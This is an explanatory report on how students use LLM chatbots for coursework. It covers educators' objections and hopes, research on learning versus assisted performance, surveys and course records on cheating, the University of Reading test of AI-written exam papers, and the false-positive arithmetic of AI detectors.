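# Educators' concerns about students using large language models, and what studies of learning show

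## What students use chatbots for, and what counts as learning

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers, essays, solutions and computer code on request. Most people use one through a chatbot, where they type a question and read the reply. OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and students soon began using it for coursework. Many teachers and lecturers have since objected that these students cheat, rely on the tool too much and fail to build the skills that coursework is meant to teach. Others hope that chatbots will give every student a private tutor, which few families can afford. Both sides are making predictions about learning that researchers can test.

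The first official reactions came before any such test. New York City's school system, the largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the tool "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked it, according to Education Week (2023). New York City's schools chancellor reversed course in May. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, Banks (2023) attributed the first response to "knee-jerk fear" and said that schools had been able to request access all along.

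### What the models can do and what students ask of them

Chatbots now do most written assignments well. For *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues at University College London gave models 18 undergraduate problems in mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics, and marked the solutions by hand against a mark scheme. Three models from late 2025 scored between 97 and 100 percent in every subject. The two that could process images scored between 94 and 100 percent on another 15 problems that required reading a diagram. A year earlier GPT-4o, then a leading model, had earned only 56 percent of the marks in electromagnetism on a longer version of the first set. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports that chatbots also achieved near-perfect accuracy on a Python course's assignments,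 including the hard ones. Some tools don't even require students to copy and paste. According to California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), community college teachers in California report that AI agents, programs that operate a web browser by themselves, log in to the course site and complete quizzes, discussions and assignments.

Students use chatbots for more than cheating. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 94 percent had used AI to help with assessed work. Sixty-one percent had asked it to explain a concept, and 49 percent had asked it to summarize an article. A quarter had generated text and edited it before using it, and 12 percent had put AI text directly into their work, up from 3 percent in the 2024 survey.

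American teenagers are more inclined to use AI for answers. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) summarises a survey of 3,000 secondary students by the nonprofit Britebound, in which 61 percent used AI to find answers to homework problems, 51 percent to explain difficult concepts and 24 percent to draft papers. Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten American teenagers do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Often the same students use AI both to get answers and to understand the work. Among teenage AI users in Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 63 percent get an answer from the tool and 66 percent say it helps them understand the work, so at least 29 percent must do both. The British question was whether a student had *ever* used AI in a given way, so a student who pasted one paragraph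 in three years counts the same as one who does so regularly.

### Assisted performance and learning

Assisted performance is how well a student does a task while the chatbot is available. Learning here means what the student can do later without the chatbot, so measuring it requires an unaided test. This distinction closely resembles an older one in psychology. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reserves the word "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer, and uses "performance" for what a teacher can observe during or just after practice. Retention, as Pan and Bjork (2020) define it, means keeping a skill over weeks, months and years, and transfer means applying it in situations unlike those in the training.

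Better performance during practice does not always mean more learning. In a 1968 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people practised following a target with a joystick, and some had another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better during training and on the first tests. Six weeks later, the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched.

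Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had participants study short passages, such as one on sea otters. Some then reread the passage, while others tried to recall it without feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered more. After two days or a week, those who had tested themselves remembered more, even though they had revisited only the roughly 70 percent they could recall. Psychologists call this kind of recall retrieval practice, and it strengthens memory. Similarly, Slamecka and Graf (1978) found that people remember a word better if they have to produce it, for example by giving the opposite of "hot", than if they read it.

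Robert Bjork calls such conditions "desirable difficulties" when they slow learners down or cause more errors during practice but improve what they retain afterwards. Bjork (2009) explains them by distinguishing retrieval strength, which is how easily a memory comes to mind now, from storage strength, which is how firmly it is embedded. Rereading a worked solution makes it easy to recall the same evening. In Bjork's theory, successfully recalling something adds more storage strength when the recall is hard.

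This research worries teachers because a student who has a chatbot solve practice problems skips the work that was meant to produce learning. Handing a mental task to a tool in this way is called cognitive offloading. The older experiments used joysticks and short passages, which are very different from a term of algebra, so they offer only a prediction about chatbots. Some offloading is also harmless. A physics student who uses a calculator for long division loses nothing the physics course was meant to teach. Nor does working without help always benefit students. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, points out that children sometimes keep working alone, without success, to put off being judged a failure. Help at that point may be more useful than another hour of effort.

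Students are poor judges of their own learning. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93 percent of undergraduates thought that studying in one block works better than spacing it out, but a century of experiments has found the opposite. So a student's report that a chatbot helped or harmed their learning is weak evidence that it did. In some surveys, most students worried about harm to their critical thinking, but Heather Schwartz of the research organisation RAND told Education Week (2026) that thinking so "isn't proof".

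### Two students, two marks

An invented example illustrates how much the two measures can differ. Ruth and Owen take the same statistics course. Ruth does the weekly homework alone and averages 74 out of 100. Owen does it with a chatbot open and averages 92, a mark that reflects the chatbot's work as well as his own. On the exam, which they take without devices, Ruth scores 71 and Owen scores 58.

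The 13-point gap between Ruth and Owen does not show that the chatbot lowered Owen's score. If Ruth had scored 55 and Owen 30 on a test in the first week, Owen would have gained 28 points over the term and Ruth only 16. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) defines a learning outcome as this difference between what a student knows before and after. Even Owen's 28-point gain would not show the chatbot's effect, because nobody observed Owen taking the course without one. Owen might have gained 35 points, or dropped out in the third week.

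### Comparing groups

Researchers cannot rerun Owen's term, so they compare groups. Suppose one class of 30 with a chatbot averages 68 on an unaided exam, another class of 30 without one averages 62, and the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) is 15 points in both. The effect size is the gap divided by the spread:

(68 − 62) / 15 = 0.4

If the scores follow a bell curve, an average student in the first class would outscore about 66 percent of the second class. Dividing by the standard deviation puts results from different tests on one scale. The same six points on an exam with a standard deviation of 30 would be an effect of only 0.2. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts a gap of 7.2 percentage points into 0.28 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 26 points.

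With 30 students in each class, chance makes an effect size of 0.4 very uncertain, and the usual 95 percent interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. With 500 in each group, it would run from about 0.3 to 0.5. The effect size also doesn't show what kind of test produced it. An effect of 0.4 could come from essays written with a chatbot or from an exam taken without one, and only the exam measures learning. Walker and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, a review for Microsoft, complain that researchers mean widely different things by "learning performance".

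A randomised controlled trial assigns the tool by chance, so the groups differ only by luck at the start, and a large enough gap at the end must come from the tool. The trial estimates the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not students use it. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, about 70 percent of the students who were allowed AI used it, and the average includes the rest. The result also depends on the comparison group, since students may learn more with a chatbot than in an hour alone with a textbook, but less than in an hour with a good teacher. A trial that lets students with a chatbot leave when they finish early also measures something different from one that keeps everyone working for the same 35 minutes.

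A before-and-after comparison sets this year's results against those from before the chatbot arrived. It is easy to do, but it gives misleading results whenever something else changed in between, as it usually has. Of the British undergraduates whom Stephenson and Armstrong polled, 65 percent said that assessment had changed significantly in response to AI, so a rise or fall in marks may reflect a different exam.

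A survey correlation is weaker evidence still, because students who say they use chatbots differ to begin with from students who say they do not. This selection problem can bias the result in either direction. Students may turn to chatbots because they are struggling, which would make the tools look harmful, or students with more advantages may adopt them first, which would make them look helpful. The surveys contain signs of both patterns in students' family backgrounds, which predict exam results with or without chatbots. In Britain, 59 percent of students from better-off households had used AI to generate text, compared with 51 percent of other students. In the Britebound survey, public-school teenagers whose parents have no four-year degree were more likely to report using AI only to get answers.

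Researchers can adjust for what they have measured. In their analysis of course records, Lehmann and colleagues compare each student's marks with the same student's marks on other questions, which removes any difference between students that stays fixed through the course. This comparison doesn't account for changes during the course, such as a bad week in which a student both falls behind and uses ChatGPT.

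The timing of the test also matters. If Roediger and Karpicke had tested students only after five minutes, their results would have favored rereading. An immediate test measures whatever is easy to recall at that moment. A delayed test, given days or weeks later, is a better measure of learning because some of that has faded by then, though even a week is short compared with the length of an education. Delayed tests also cost more to run, and some students will drop out or revise before taking them.

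### Different ways of using the same tool

Students with access to a chatbot can use it in very different ways. Lehmann and colleagues call use *substitutive* when the LLM does the work an exercise was meant for the student to do, such as writing the solution to a practice problem. Use is *complementary* when the student still does the work and asks the LLM for explanations, hints or feedback. They also divide learning into the number of topics a student covers and how well the student understands each one, since a student who hands over the exercises can get through more topics while understanding each of them less. A quick quiz across the whole syllabus might therefore favour substitutive use, while a searching question on a single topic might favour complementary use.

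Other researchers make nearly the same distinction under other names. Contractor and Reyes use chat logs to sort students' use of AI into "automation", where AI does the work for them, and "augmentation", where they work with it. Nelson-Le Gall, writing about children asking teachers and classmates for help, separated "executive" help-seeking, where the child wants someone else to solve the problem, from "instrumental" help-seeking, where the child wants just enough help to solve it alone. *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this older distinction to chatbots and treats executive help-seeking as offloading.

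The match is imperfect because Nelson-Le Gall's terms concern what the learner intends, whereas a chat log records only what the learner typed. A student who requests a full solution, studies it and then works the next problem unaided has made a request that looks executive but has an instrumental purpose. Nelson-Le Gall also allows that some problems call for executive help, and that the harm comes from continuing to rely on it. Complementary use has a risk too because, as Lehmann and colleagues note, a student who has everything explained may put less effort into working it out.

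Selection can bias comparisons even within a randomised trial, because students choose how to use the chatbot. Those who ask for explanations may be more motivated than those who ask for answers, so a difference in learning between them is only a correlation. One way to address this is to randomly assign students to either an ordinary chatbot or one with guardrails, meaning instructions or design features that stop it from simply giving the answer.

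Teachers who speak of students "losing" skills may mean either of two things. One is skill erosion, in which a student loses a skill they already had. For example, a third-year student who once planned essays unaided now cannot. The other is failure to acquire the skill. A first-year student who has used a chatbot for every essay may never have learned to plan one. The remedies differ, because people usually relearn an old skill faster than they learn a new one. To show erosion, researchers must have measured the skill before the student started using a chatbot, whereas to show a failure to acquire it, they need a comparison with similar beginners who learned without one. An experiment that teaches novices an unfamiliar topic, with or without a chatbot, can provide evidence only about acquisition.

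## What educators object to and what they hope for

Educators disagree about whether chatbots are good for students. In June and July 2025, Education Week's research centre asked 559 American teachers, principals and district administrators what effect platforms like ChatGPT would have on education. About a third expected a "somewhat negative" effect and another third a "somewhat positive" one (Prothero, 2025, *Is AI Good for Students?*). The rest split fairly evenly between neutral, very negative and very positive.

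### How the answers depend on the question

University teachers in a larger survey were gloomier. For *The AI Challenge* (2026), Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities surveyed 1,057 American faculty members online between 29 October and 26 November 2025. Asked how AI tools were most likely to affect student learning outcomes at their institution over the next five years, 62 percent said for the worse and 27 percent for the better. The two organisations contacted faculty from their own list and warn that the results do not generalise to all faculty. Some 37 percent of respondents taught arts and humanities, and 26 percent never used AI tools themselves.

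Schoolteachers and lecturers elsewhere can sound much more hopeful. *AI is changing how students learn* (McQuiston, 2025) summarises a University of Southern California survey, released in September 2025, of 1,505 teachers in the United States, India, Qatar, Colombia and the Philippines. Many worried about plagiarism and diminished creativity, but 73 percent believed that AI can improve student outcomes. Their greater optimism may reflect differences in the questions asked as well as the countries surveyed. A lecturer can believe that AI *can* improve outcomes and also that it will most likely worsen them at a college where students use it to skip the reading.

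Educators also expect more harm than they have seen. For *Teachers worried about students cheating with AI*, DeJager (2026) surveyed 303 school staff in Wisconsin and 132 elsewhere in the United States from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Neither group was nationally representative. Asked what impact, if any, they had noticed AI having on students' behaviour, mental health or engagement, 19 percent in Wisconsin and 33 percent elsewhere chose reduced critical thinking or problem-solving from a list of options. On the faculty questionnaire, 90 percent expected at least some loss of critical thinking when asked how far AI tools "may impact students in the future". Asked about effects so far, 48 percent of the same faculty said AI had made their students' research worse, and 20 percent said it had made it better.

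In a 2026 survey by the National Education Union, a British teachers' union, 66 percent of secondary teachers but only 28 percent of primary teachers said that AI had reduced pupils' critical thinking (Fox, *Teachers say critical thinking among students is declining due to AI use*). New Zealand's school inspectors surveyed 859 teachers early in 2026, and more than half were concerned that students' current, unplanned use of AI was harming their critical thinking (Education Review Office, *Ready or not*, 2026). In an NPR/Ipsos poll, a majority of American schoolteachers also worried that AI makes it harder for students to learn to think for themselves (Gaines, *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, 2026).

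Teachers see their students every week, so their observations deserve some weight. But a teacher who notices weaker thinking is comparing past and present from memory, over a period that also included pandemic school closures.

### The objections

Academic dishonesty and plagiarism were the most common worries in DeJager's survey, named by 65 percent of respondents in Wisconsin and 74 percent elsewhere. Part of the objection is that students break rules. A high-school theatre teacher in Texas told Education Week that students had tried to write plays with AI after explicit instructions not to. Teachers also lose a way to find out what a class has understood and to decide what to teach next. Brookings' *Trust and learning in the age of AI* (2026), a tip sheet for parents, warns that they cannot use homework for this when AI has done the work. In DeJager's example, a paragraph explaining the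 theme of a short story used to show whether the student had read and understood the story, but now it may show only that the student typed in the question. About half of DeJager's respondents were concerned about this difficulty in assessing learning.

Faculty disagree about what counts as cheating. In the Elon University and AAC&U survey, 76 percent said that a student who has AI write a first draft and then edits it is cheating. Only 52 percent said the same of a student who asks AI for a detailed outline and follows it, while 29 percent called this legitimate and 18 percent were unsure. When a student writes a paper, gives AI the draft and the marking criteria, and makes whatever changes it recommends for an A, 45 percent called this legitimate and 34 percent called it cheating. Although 78 percent of these faculty said that cheating had increased on their campus, they were not all counting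 the same acts as cheating.

A student can obey every rule and still rely on a chatbot too much. In the survey reported by Watson and Rainie (2026), 95 percent of faculty expected over-reliance to some degree, and 76 percent expected a lot of it. One respondent wrote that students are "giving over their thinking power every time they rely on AI". A Florida science teacher told Education Week that over the previous two years, more students had tried to get away with little or no effort by having AI do their work. Students who always have a chatbot available may not find out what they can't do without it until they take an exam where it isn't allowed.

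Many educators think students' use of AI does the most damage in writing. In their comments, faculty worried that AI undermines deep reading, sustained attention and "writing as thinking", the idea that people work out what they think by drafting. A student may notice halfway through writing a paragraph that the argument fails, and loses that chance if AI writes the paragraph. CSBA's *AI’s risks and benefits according to teachers and students* reports that 71 percent of teachers surveyed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, worried at least somewhat that AI weakens skills such as writing, reading comprehension and research.

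"Critical thinking" is harder to define. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025), in *Don't Forget the Teachers*, interviewed 23 educators, nearly all American, between November 2023 and February 2024. One said that students "tend to lose that critical thinking skill" because they can just ask for answers. This could mean that students lose a skill they had or that they never acquire it. Researchers testing the claim must also define the skill, for instance as the ability to spot a weak argument without help.

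Another worry is that students believe what chatbots tell them. LLMs sometimes state falsehoods fluently, an error known as hallucination, and ten of the 23 educators had noticed one. One educator described pupils who read a misconception on ChatGPT at home and accept it because "the computer said it", which undoes what they learned in class. Most felt they could handle such errors in the classroom by checking material beforehand or teaching students to check facts. They worried more about homework, where no teacher is present to correct the mistake. Models have become much more accurate since those interviews, as their near-perfect marks on undergraduate physics problems show. This weakens the concern for standard coursework, though students who rarely catch a chatbot in an error may also stop checking.

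Some teachers describe a loss of motivation. The theatre teacher in Texas found it discouraging that students "would rather cheat than take an opportunity to be creative". A student may see little point in spending a week on a script when a chatbot can produce a better one in seconds. Among the faculty, 83 percent expected AI to shorten attention spans. They were more positive about using AI in their own teaching, where 20 percent said it had improved student engagement and 11 percent said it had made engagement worse. Another 25 percent saw little change, and most of the others did not use AI for this. These answers concern teaching that the lecturer designed, so they provide little evidence about what happens when students use chatbots on their own.

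Suspicion can damage relations between teachers and students even when nobody has cheated. Brookings notes that in 2024 more than half of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 said AI had made them "more distrustful" of whether students' work was authentic. Researchers at Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving surveyed more than 1,000 American public-school teachers and principals in April and May 2025, and interviewed students as late as June 2026. According to ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026), the researchers describe a "two-way suspicion" in which teachers and students each suspect the other of using AI. Some students said they had held back their best work for fear of being falsely accused.

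That fear has some basis. An educator told Harvey and her colleagues about a student whose programme wanted to expel her after detection software rated her work 98 percent AI-generated. The student said she had written it in Chinese, put it through Google Translate and the writing assistant Grammarly, and had a friend correct it. Honest students may also avoid discussing AI with their instructors. Söken (2026), in *What Your Students Aren’t Telling You About AI*, writes that students do not ask about it because asking "can sound like confessing".

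The last common objection is that AI will help some students more than others. Eighty-one percent of the faculty expected it to widen digital inequities. Five of the educators whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed raised concerns about the cost to schools, and one complained that companies often sell their tools only to whole schools or districts, so well-off districts buy them and struggling ones do not. The educators showed little concern when the interviewers suggested that students from some backgrounds might be less equipped to use the tools. Instruction may be uneven too, since only a third of New Zealand's school leaders told the Education Review Office that their school explicitly teaches students how to use AI for learning.

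### The hopes

In the survey by Elon University and AAC&U, 61 percent of faculty thought AI would enhance and customise learning at least to some extent, the only one of four listed benefits that a majority expected. In the five-country survey, 69 percent of teachers said AI enables more personalised learning. A teacher with 30 students usually has to choose one explanation for all of them, while a chatbot can explain a step again in the evening, in simpler words and with another example. It may also help students who put off asking for help because they fear looking stupid, a habit that Nelson-Le Gall described long before chatbots.

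Beck Tench, who led the Harvard research, told ABC News that teachers no longer get the questions students would once have asked them, because students take those questions to chatbots. This makes it harder for teachers to notice when several students have the same question and part of a lesson needs repeating.

New Zealand's inspectors found that both students and teachers reported better effects on learning when students used AI to generate ideas, help them solve problems or check work than when they had it produce the work. The chief review officer, David Ferguson, said in the Education Review Office's *Most NZ principals, teachers, students using AI* (2026) that AI can help students develop ideas but can also "do the thinking for them". This contrast is close to the distinction between complementary and substitutive use, although asking for help with a problem can be either.

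Fast feedback is another attraction. A chatbot can comment on a draft in time for the student to revise it, whereas comments that arrive two weeks after an essay reach a student who has moved on. The University of Southern California researchers built a writing tool, ABE, that takes students through activities such as strengthening an argument or exploring a counterargument. Students reported using it as a companion rather than to generate whole drafts. Faculty are reluctant to use AI for feedback themselves. In the American survey, 19 percent had ever used it to comment on student work, and 71 percent said a lecturer who grades essays with AI is cheating.

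Students without tutors should gain the most from explanation and feedback, since many of them have nobody at home to ask. Harvey and colleagues explain that American schools faced learning losses from the pandemic just as their relief funds were about to expire, and promoters offered AI as a relatively cheap way to teach each student at the right level. This hope conflicts with the objection about unequal access. The gap between richer and poorer students should narrow if chatbots are cheap and students use them well, but widen if the best tools and instruction go to those who already have more.

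People who study in a second language have another reason to want help. In *Still emerging*, Song (2026) surveyed staff and students at one institution. Students were more positive than staff about the likely gains, and they mainly used the tools to improve their language and produce text. Cawley (2026), in *'We need to move beyond a climate of suspicion'*, also reported major gaps between how students and lecturers see AI. Correcting a chemistry student's grammar may let the marker see how well the student understands chemistry, but in an English composition course it replaces part of the exercise. Forty percent of the American faculty expected AI to improve students' ability to write clearly and persuasively, and 58 percent expected little or no improvement.

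Some educators hope students will learn to use AI well, a skill that an unaided test cannot measure. A principal in California told Education Week that schools which ignore AI leave students vulnerable to misusing it or being left behind, and 49 percent of the American faculty called AI literacy very or extremely important for their students. If they are right, students who have practised with AI should produce better work with it, regardless of how well they work alone. Teachers also hope to save time, and more than half of those in New Zealand said AI was making their job easier overall, though students benefit only if teachers spend the saved time on them.

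### What developers and educators worry about

Harvey and colleagues also interviewed staff at six companies and nonprofits that build educational software with LLMs. They asked each person an open question about concerns before prompting them with harms from two well-known lists of LLM risks, so the first answers show which problems people think of on their own. The researchers then sorted the harms by what someone would have to observe to measure them. A false or offensive answer is visible in the LLM's output, but finding out whether a student has learned less requires observing the student.

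The developers put much of their effort into controlling the output. They filtered offensive messages, removed personal information and had staff review flagged content, and some used LLMs only to write material that a person would check. One feared that a single tweet about an inappropriate reply to a student could end the product. Only two of the six developers mentioned measures against academic dishonesty. The educators felt fairly well equipped to handle bad output themselves, for instance by discussing a biased answer with the class.

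Unprompted, 15 of the 23 educators said that LLMs could inhibit learning, and seven worried about students' social development. One of the seven predicted that pupils who dislike group work would get answers from AI instead. Seventeen educators mentioned the time they spent learning about the tools. None of the developers brought up social development, teachers' workload, teachers' autonomy or inequality between schools.

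Harvey and colleagues conclude that developers focus almost exclusively on technical harms, but their own interviews suggest that developers and educators differ less than this about learning. Five of the six developers raised, without prompting, the need to measure whether their tool helps students learn, but they had no agreed way to do it. Most collected ratings or comments from users, which are weak evidence of learning. Only one planned to compare the academic performance of students who had the chatbot with that of students using an older version without it. The sample of educators was not typical, since 14 of the 23 already had a positive opinion of LLMs and many taught science or mathematics. A sample with more English teachers might have put writing higher on the list.

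### Concerns that do not depend on test scores

Even if a large trial found that students with and without chatbots scored the same on every unaided exam, much of the concern about trust would remain. Students would still suffer from false accusations, and teachers would still lose something by having to read each good essay with suspicion.

Fairness would remain an issue, because coursework marks help decide who passes, wins a scholarship or gets a university place. If one student pays for a better chatbot and another follows a rule against using any, the first may get the higher mark even though both have learned the same amount. Clear rules and supervised exams could reduce this unfairness without changing how much anyone learns.

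A student who submits a chatbot's work as their own is being dishonest about who wrote it, even if they could have done just as well alone. This may also harm other students if employers stop trusting what a degree certifies. Watson and Rainie report that 74 percent of the faculty expected AI to damage the integrity and value of degrees. A few objections are broader and could not be resolved by exam results. One respondent argued that ethics comes before other considerations because companies built current AI on "intellectual theft".

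### Predictions that researchers can test

The other concerns and the hopes lead to predictions about what students will do. In the table, "control group" means similar students who study without a chatbot. The table includes trust, fairness and authorship only where they have countable consequences.

| Concern or hope | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating hides what students know | Coursework marks become a poorer guide to unaided exam marks than they were before chatbots | Coursework predicts exam marks as well as before |
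| Over-reliance | Students who practise with a chatbot do better during practice but score below the control group on a later unaided test | They match or beat the control group unaided |
| Weaker writing | After a term of AI help, students write worse unaided essays, as judged by markers who do not know who had help | Markers rate the two groups' essays equally |
| Weaker critical thinking | Chatbot users score lower on unaided tests of judging arguments and evidence | Their scores hold steady or rise |
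| Wrong answers taken on trust | Students repeat a chatbot's errors on unaided tests, and the control group makes those errors less often | Both groups make those errors equally often |
| Loss of motivation | Chatbot users give up sooner on hard unaided problems | They persist as long as the control group |
| Damaged trust | Students ask teachers fewer questions, and more honest students report false accusations | Neither number changes as chatbot use grows |
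| Unequal access | The gap in unaided scores between richer and poorer students widens | The gap stays the same or narrows |
| Explanation on demand | Students who can ask a chatbot for explanations beat the control group on a delayed unaided test | They do no better once the chatbot is gone |
| Fast feedback | Students who get chatbot comments on one essay write a better next essay unaided | Only the essay that received comments improves |
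| Help for students without tutors | Unaided scores rise most among students who have no tutor | Students with tutors gain as much or more |
| Support for second-language writers | In subject courses, their marks for content move closer to those of native speakers; in language courses, their unaided writing improves | Only the polish of the submitted text improves |
| Preparation for work with AI | Students who have practised with AI do better on new tasks *with* it than students who have not | Beginners catch up within a few hours |

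## Cheating, detection and what a coursework mark still shows

Handing in a chatbot's work hides what a student knows only if the work earns a respectable mark and the marker doesn't notice that a chatbot wrote it. In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading in England tested whether such work would meet both conditions when their own colleagues marked it.

### The Reading test

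For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues entered AI-written papers in five undergraduate psychology exams. The university set up accounts for 33 invented students. Two of the researchers used these accounts to submit 63 papers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which were mixed with 1,134 papers from real students.

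Students took all five exams at home, and the university's rules allowed them to use books and the internet but not AI. Three exams required four short answers within two and a half hours, and two required a 1,500-word essay within eight hours. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with the same brief instruction and submitted its answers almost unedited. The markers didn't know about the study, but they had guidance on spotting misconduct, such as looking for answers that seemed too good to be true or that drew on material from outside the module. The exam software had no AI detector.

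Markers flagged four of the 63 AI papers and missed 94 percent. The flags could be for any kind of poor practice, and only two mentioned AI. On average, the unflagged AI papers scored about five percentage points higher than the students' papers, or just over half a degree classification. Only 16 percent of the students' papers scored higher than the median AI paper in the same module.

To see how consistent this lead was, the researchers repeatedly drew a random sample of real papers from each module, equal in number to its AI papers, and compared the two medians. The AI papers had the higher median in 83.4 percent of the draws, but this figure roughly averages very different results. They had the higher median in almost every draw in four modules, but in only 19 percent of draws in the one final-year module. That module had just three AI essays, so it is weak evidence that advanced work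 was safe even then.

Scarfe and colleagues suspected that many of the real students had also used AI, so the comparison is not strictly between GPT-4 and unaided students. Marking was also anonymous, so the Reading markers could not notice a sudden change in a student's style, as a schoolteacher who has read a pupil's work all year might. The test measured only how often markers missed AI papers, not how often they suspected honest students.

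Models have improved since 2023, when GPT-4 could not reliably write 1,500 words in one go and the researchers had to join two or three pieces together. Scarfe and colleagues thought the final-year result was consistent with AI struggling with abstract reasoning, but the models that earned nearly full marks on University College London's physics problems in late 2025 show much less of that weakness. In 2023 a person also had to log in, copy the question and paste the answer. The AI agents that California's community college teachers describe do all of this themselves, so a full record of activity on the course site no longer shows that the student was there.

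### Whether more students cheat

Surveys of American high-school students have found little change in cheating since ChatGPT's release. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) compared anonymous answers from three schools before and after the release and found that self-reported cheating had stayed relatively stable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*, surveyed 4,354 students in six schools a year and a half after the release and also found that patterns of cheating had not changed. Cheating was already common before ChatGPT, and according to Vox, several studies in the 2010s found that more than 80 percent of high-school students cheated.

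Newer figures come from Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford University. Its *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares three rounds of surveys between early 2024 and autumn 2025, the smallest with 6,499 students. Most kinds of cheating held steady, but students reported less working together on tasks they were supposed to do alone, slightly less copying of homework and slightly more unauthorised use of AI. *The End of Homework* (Toppo, 2026) gives results from the group's latest study, of nearly 30,000 students. In the month before the survey, 32.7 percent had copied someone else's homework and 32.8 percent had used AI as an unauthorised aid.

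Denise Pope, who co-founded Challenge Success, told Toppo that students are swapping one shortcut for another. The small fall in copying as AI use rose is consistent with this, but the two nearly equal percentages cannot show it, because some students do both. Pope also co-wrote the study of six schools, so the surveys are not independent evidence.

All these surveys depend on students admitting what they did. Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues checked such admissions by tracking how 70 undergraduates did their coursework. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), 20 percent relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course, and more than half of the students who clearly used AI denied it. High-school students may be equally reluctant to admit it, in which case the true share could be well above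 32.8 percent. But the same paper also cites surveys of undergraduates that used methods designed to encourage honest answers and reported lower rates of AI cheating.

Some students do not report cheating because they do not think they have cheated. In *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of how students justify using AI in academic writing, one student reasons that the text "wasn't written by another human", so nobody's idea was stolen. Another regards the assignments as busywork not worth the time. Pope pointed out in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Education that schools never counted help from a parent or tutor as cheating, and students in focus groups ask why a chatbot is different.

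In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, 59 percent of American teenagers said that students at their school use chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College and a national sample of 1,003, and found that students report much more misuse by their peers than by themselves. Both kinds of report are probably biased, because people understate their own misconduct and a few conspicuous cheats can make cheating seem universal.

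Course records don't depend on students admitting what they did. In *Argus*, Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) analysed 42,695 homework submissions from six spring offerings of a programming course at Purdue University in Indiana, all under the same instructor. Their software, also called Argus, gives each student a suspicion score based on features of the code and the record of how the student wrote it. The average score was 1.1 in 2020, 1.8 in 2024, 4.2 in 2025 and 11.9 in 2026. After reviewing the highest-scoring cases by hand, staff concluded that 267 of the 584 students who took the first midterm in 2026, or 45.7 percent, had used an LLM on at least one assignment. The developers tuned the software to recent models' code, so it may have missed some use in 2023 and 2024. Even so, the rise is large enough to show that something has changed in this course.

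An older program that looks for similarities between students' code found about two or three suspicious pairs per assignment, far fewer than in earlier years. Racovan and colleagues point out that LLM-written code doesn't have to resemble anyone else's. The number would also fall if students were replacing one shortcut with another, as Pope suggests.

The Purdue figures and the high-school surveys can both be right, because they count different things. A survey of whether students cheated in the past month counts one copied worksheet the same as a month of outsourced homework. A chatbot is always available, unlike a friend's finished homework, so the number of students who cheat could stay level while each hands over much more of the work.

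### How detectors fail

AI detectors estimate whether a person or an LLM wrote a text. They sometimes mistake AI-written text for human writing (a false negative) or human writing for AI-written text (a false positive).

The first detectors were poor. Scarfe and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew its own, which recognised only 26 percent of AI-written text. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to collect and grade coursework, at first claimed to catch 97 percent of ChatGPT's writing with a false-positive rate below 1 percent. The company later acknowledged that results in real use differed from its laboratory results, and that false positives were more common when the tool judged less than a fifth of a document to be AI-written.

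Outside tests gave worse figures. DeJager, in an article republished by Stuff, cites a study of 14 detectors in which false-positive rates reached 50 percent and false-negative rates reached 100 percent. On average, the tools mistook about 20 percent of AI-generated texts for human writing. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that detectors flagged essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated at an average rate of 61.3 percent. Both sets of figures describe detectors from 2023, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of current products. Racovan and colleagues cite a test in which general-purpose detectors were about 50 percent accurate on computer code, which is no better than chance when half the samples are AI-written.

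Even a fairly accurate detector can flag many innocent students, because most of the essays it checks may be the students' own work. Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, and 100 of them had AI write it. A detector that catches 80 percent of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag 80 students who cheated and 45 who didn't. Of the 125 students flagged, 36 percent would be innocent.

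In general, if c is the share of essays that AI wrote, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-positive rate, then:

innocent share of the accused = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + dc]

The result depends heavily on how common cheating is, as the table shows for a detector that always catches 80 percent of AI-written essays.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False-positive rate | Cheats flagged | Honest students flagged | Innocent share of the accused |
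|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 400 | 5% | 320 | 30 | 9% |

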